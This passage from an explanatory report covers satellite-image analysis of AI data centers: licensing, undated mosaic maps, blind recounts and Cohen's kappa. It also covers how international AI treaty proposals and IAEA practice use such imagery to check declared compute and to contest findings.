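The gaps are mostly in the judgments that connect the evidence to the result, such as the unlisted power estimates for Abilene and the unstated number of turning fans at Huntsville. In these cases, a second analyst can check the arithmetic but not the choice that produced the final number.

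Published estimates also change. Epoch AI's projection of Abilene's IT power, for example, fell in October 2026. The group keeps a changelog, and its suggested citation for the database includes an access date. Later readers can tell from the date that a number may have changed, but they can't recover the old table from it. The safest course is to download the table on the day of use and keep it with the record.

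### Image licenses and undated maps

Epoch AI lets anyone reuse its data with credit, but the satellite images belong to companies such as Airbus. Commercial licenses vary, but they commonly let a buyer publish a lower-resolution or annotated picture without allowing them to share the full-resolution file. Readers can then see the analyst's outlines, though the picture may be too coarse for them to count fans.

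An analyst can avoid much of this problem by publishing the image's catalog number and a table of every unit's coordinates, type and status. A second analyst can then buy the image, which costs $19 for a site of up to 1 km² at SkyWatch's starting price, and check the table against it. Analysts who expect a dispute can also ask the seller for a license that covers more than one organization. Anyone can republish Sentinel-2 images with credit, so they don't have this problem.

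Many online maps are mosaics, which join images from several dates into one continuous picture, so the date on the screen may apply to only part of it. A campus 2 km long can lie across a seam, with one hall shown roofless in March and the next shown finished in August. Shadows often reveal the seam because their length or direction changes abruptly there.

Some dates record when a map was released, not when the image was taken. Esri's Wayback archive, for example, sorts old versions of its world map by release date, and the user has to click on a place to find out when a satellite photographed it. A release date can still set the latest possible date for construction. If a map released on June 1 shows a roof, the roof was up by June 1. But if the map shows no roof, the roof may still have gone up months before the release, so the release date can't set the earliest possible date.

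### Blind recounts

Even with a perfect image, someone has to decide what the boxes in it are. A Federation of American Scientists article, written by someone with years of professional experience, calls image analysis "a complicated art". Experience makes a correct reading more likely, but it doesn't let readers check that reading. OHCHR asks investigators to distinguish information from their own judgments, which at least shows readers what needs checking. In the specimen record, for example, "24 small fans" is an observation and "air-cooled" is a judgment.

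A blind recount tests both. The second analyst receives the original image, the site boundary and the counting rule, but not the first analyst's count or outlines, or the capacity that the company claims. After the second analyst has marked every unit, the two compare their marks one by one:

agreement = units both marked / (units both marked + units only one marked)

Suppose both analysts count 60 chillers, but only 56 of their marks are on the same boxes. Each has marked four boxes that the other hasn't, so they agree on 56 of the 64 boxes that at least one of them marked, or 88 percent. A report should give this figure alongside the two totals, and keep the original marks even after the analysts have settled their differences.

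The marks also give a rough estimate of how many chillers both analysts missed. If every mark is a real chiller and the analysts miss chillers independently, the true total is about 60 × 60 / 56, or 64.3. Together they found 64, so they probably missed few or none. The estimate is too low if deep shade hid the same chillers from both.

Agreement on the type of equipment needs a correction for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

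kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts classify 100 boxes. Each labels 90 as chillers and 10 as generators, and they agree on 90 of the boxes. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 82 percent of the boxes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

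The 50-site check that Goldberg and colleagues describe is a useful model, but its result doesn't apply to equipment counts because recognizing a construction phase is a different task from counting chillers.

SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI counted 121. The close match is encouraging, but it didn't come from a blind recount of one image. The images were taken 17 days apart, so xAI may have added two chillers in between, and the totals alone don't show whether the two groups marked the same objects as chillers.

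Two analysts can also agree on a mistake. If both have learned that a few large fans mean a cooling tower, both will misidentify large condensers, and kappa can still be perfect. Checking a permit or a photograph taken from the side is a better safeguard against this error than a third count.

### What treaty proposals ask of satellite images

The stakes would be higher if governments used these methods to check on each other. Several researchers have studied how to verify an international agreement on AI, such as a limit on the largest training runs. Under such an agreement, states might have to declare their data centers or chips, and the other parties would look for false declarations and undeclared sites.

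Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a hypothetical system in which satellites look for undeclared data centers, secret chip factories under construction and undeclared building work at known data centers. Baker draws on the history of nuclear treaties, in which the first US–Soviet arms limits relied largely on satellites and later treaties added inspections. Baker argues that even false declarations are useful, because a state that has to report each facility must tell a more detailed lie, which is easier to disprove.

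Arms control treaties also contain rules that make satellite images more informative. Some ban deliberate concealment, such as putting nets over mobile missiles, and some require states to display certain weapons by opening the roofs above them. An AI treaty could require builders to leave a hall's foundations uncovered until a satellite has photographed them. But Baker warns that satellite images can be ambiguous, and would resolve suspicions about a particular site with challenge inspections, which can take place almost anywhere in a country.

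Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list remote sensing among ten methods and note that a state can use it without the other side's permission. They suggest that satellite images with pixels smaller than a meter could identify cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. Identifying cooling units is realistic, but identifying the movement of equipment is doubtful. A server rack normally arrives inside a truck, and even outdoors and unwrapped it would be only a few pixels across in a 30 cm image, because it takes up about half a square meter.

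Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat is difficult to mask. But their own list of evasion techniques includes building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water, which weakens that argument. Infrared imaging would make hiding a large site more expensive, but a state willing to pay for unusual cooling might still avoid detection.

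In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would concentrate on tracking chips instead of data centers. Their main concern is distributed training, in which several sites work on the same AI model. A state could split 100,000 H100s evenly among 20 sites. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold for reliable detection, and Scher and Thiergart think it is probably too little power to help anyone detect a secret data center. They argue that a state could afford to split the work even if doing so raised the cost by 30 percent.

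The problem would grow as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate at which computing per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 a year, so after two years the same computing would need only about 2.3 MW per site. Their argument is convincing for a state that already has the chips. This is why they want to track chips from the factory, and they report that fewer than 20 factories make them. They would still monitor data-center construction as a second source of evidence.

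*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite images a smaller role. Its co-authors include Lennart Heim, who had questioned the value of such images for tracking computing power. The report proposes six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Satellite and aerial images are among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which the report describes as too limited in scope or too easy to evade to be sufficient alone.

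Satellite images can still be useful when they don't show a data center, because a state's efforts to hide from satellites can expose the project in other ways. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater. Few companies have experience with underwater data centers, so the state might have to hire one of them, and an employee could report the project.

### How the IAEA uses satellite images

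The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long used satellite images in a supporting role. According to IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the agency routinely uses commercial images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities, and follows up with the states when necessary. In 2014, it analyzed more than 400 satellite images and carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks in the field (IAEA, 2015).

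Karen Steinmaus, then head of the IAEA's State Infrastructure Analysis Section, pointed out in the IAEA Bulletin (2016) that satellite images become more important where inspectors can't go. On February 2, 2026, for example, Iran told the agency that normal inspections were legally untenable and impracticable after attacks on the country. Four days later, the agency informed Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle activity around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan (IAEA, 2026).

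Images of that kind can show that vehicles came and went, but not what they carried. An AI inspectorate monitoring a loading dock would have the same problem as the agency has at a tunnel. The agency described the activity to Iran, which gave Iran a specific observation to explain or dispute.

### Checking a declaration, and contesting the result

Under an AI treaty, a state might declare the six facts in the table. The middle columns apply when clear images at 30 cm resolution or finer are available from several dates.

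| Declared fact | Images can confirm | Images can contradict | Images leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A matching building at the coordinates | Empty land or a different building there | Whether the state has other sites |
| Buildings | Number, size and layout | A missing hall or an undeclared one | Underground and interior rooms |
| Stage | Roof and outdoor equipment in place by a date | A "finished" hall with no roof | Installation of servers |
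| Cooling | Type and number of outdoor units | Many more or fewer units than declared | Indoor equipment; which units are spares |
| Power | Capacity, within a broad range | A figure far outside that range | Electricity actually used |
| Chips | Nothing directly | More chips than the site could power or cool | Type, number and use |

The last row is better at ruling out declarations that are too high than ones that are too low, but a state that was breaking a limit on chips would declare too few. A declaration of 100,000 H100s in Hall 3 would be easy to reject, because they would need about 145 MW and the top of the range for the hall's cooling is 106 MW. If the state declared 10,000, which need about 15 MW, the images would show far more cooling than necessary, but the extra capacity could be for servers that haven't arrived rather than for hidden chips.

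If the state declared 60 MW of IT power for Hall 3, the estimate of 71 MW wouldn't contradict it, because the estimate's range is 51 to 106 MW. A declaration of 30 MW would fall outside that range and justify a question, but it wouldn't prove a violation, since the state might have installed spare chillers or planned for growth.

Some honest declarations will fall outside the estimated range. If the range covers the true value 80 percent of the time, checking 100 accurate declarations would produce about 20 apparent contradictions. If the errors are symmetrical, about ten of those sites would seem to have more power than declared. If a treaty treated every such result as a violation, states or companies would be falsely accused over about ten sites.

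A state that wants to contest a finding should therefore receive the whole record behind it. It could buy the image by its catalog number and commission its own blind recount. It could also argue that the analyst misidentified the equipment or misdated the image, and support its case with the chillers' data sheets or a dated photograph of an empty pad. If the two sides still disagreed about the count, a third analyst accepted by both could repeat the count without seeing either result.

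Others cannot check an accusation that rests on a secret image from a spy satellite. Baker notes that evidence from national intelligence agencies may not be credible internationally, because the documents they share could be fake. A commercial image that anyone can buy is often a better basis for a public accusation, even if a government has a sharper image.

A better image won't settle a dispute about the inside of the building. Nuclear treaties often let the verifying side ask for more information, and some authorize a challenge inspection if the answer is unsatisfactory. At Hall 3, inspectors could count the servers and find out whether the extra chillers were spares.
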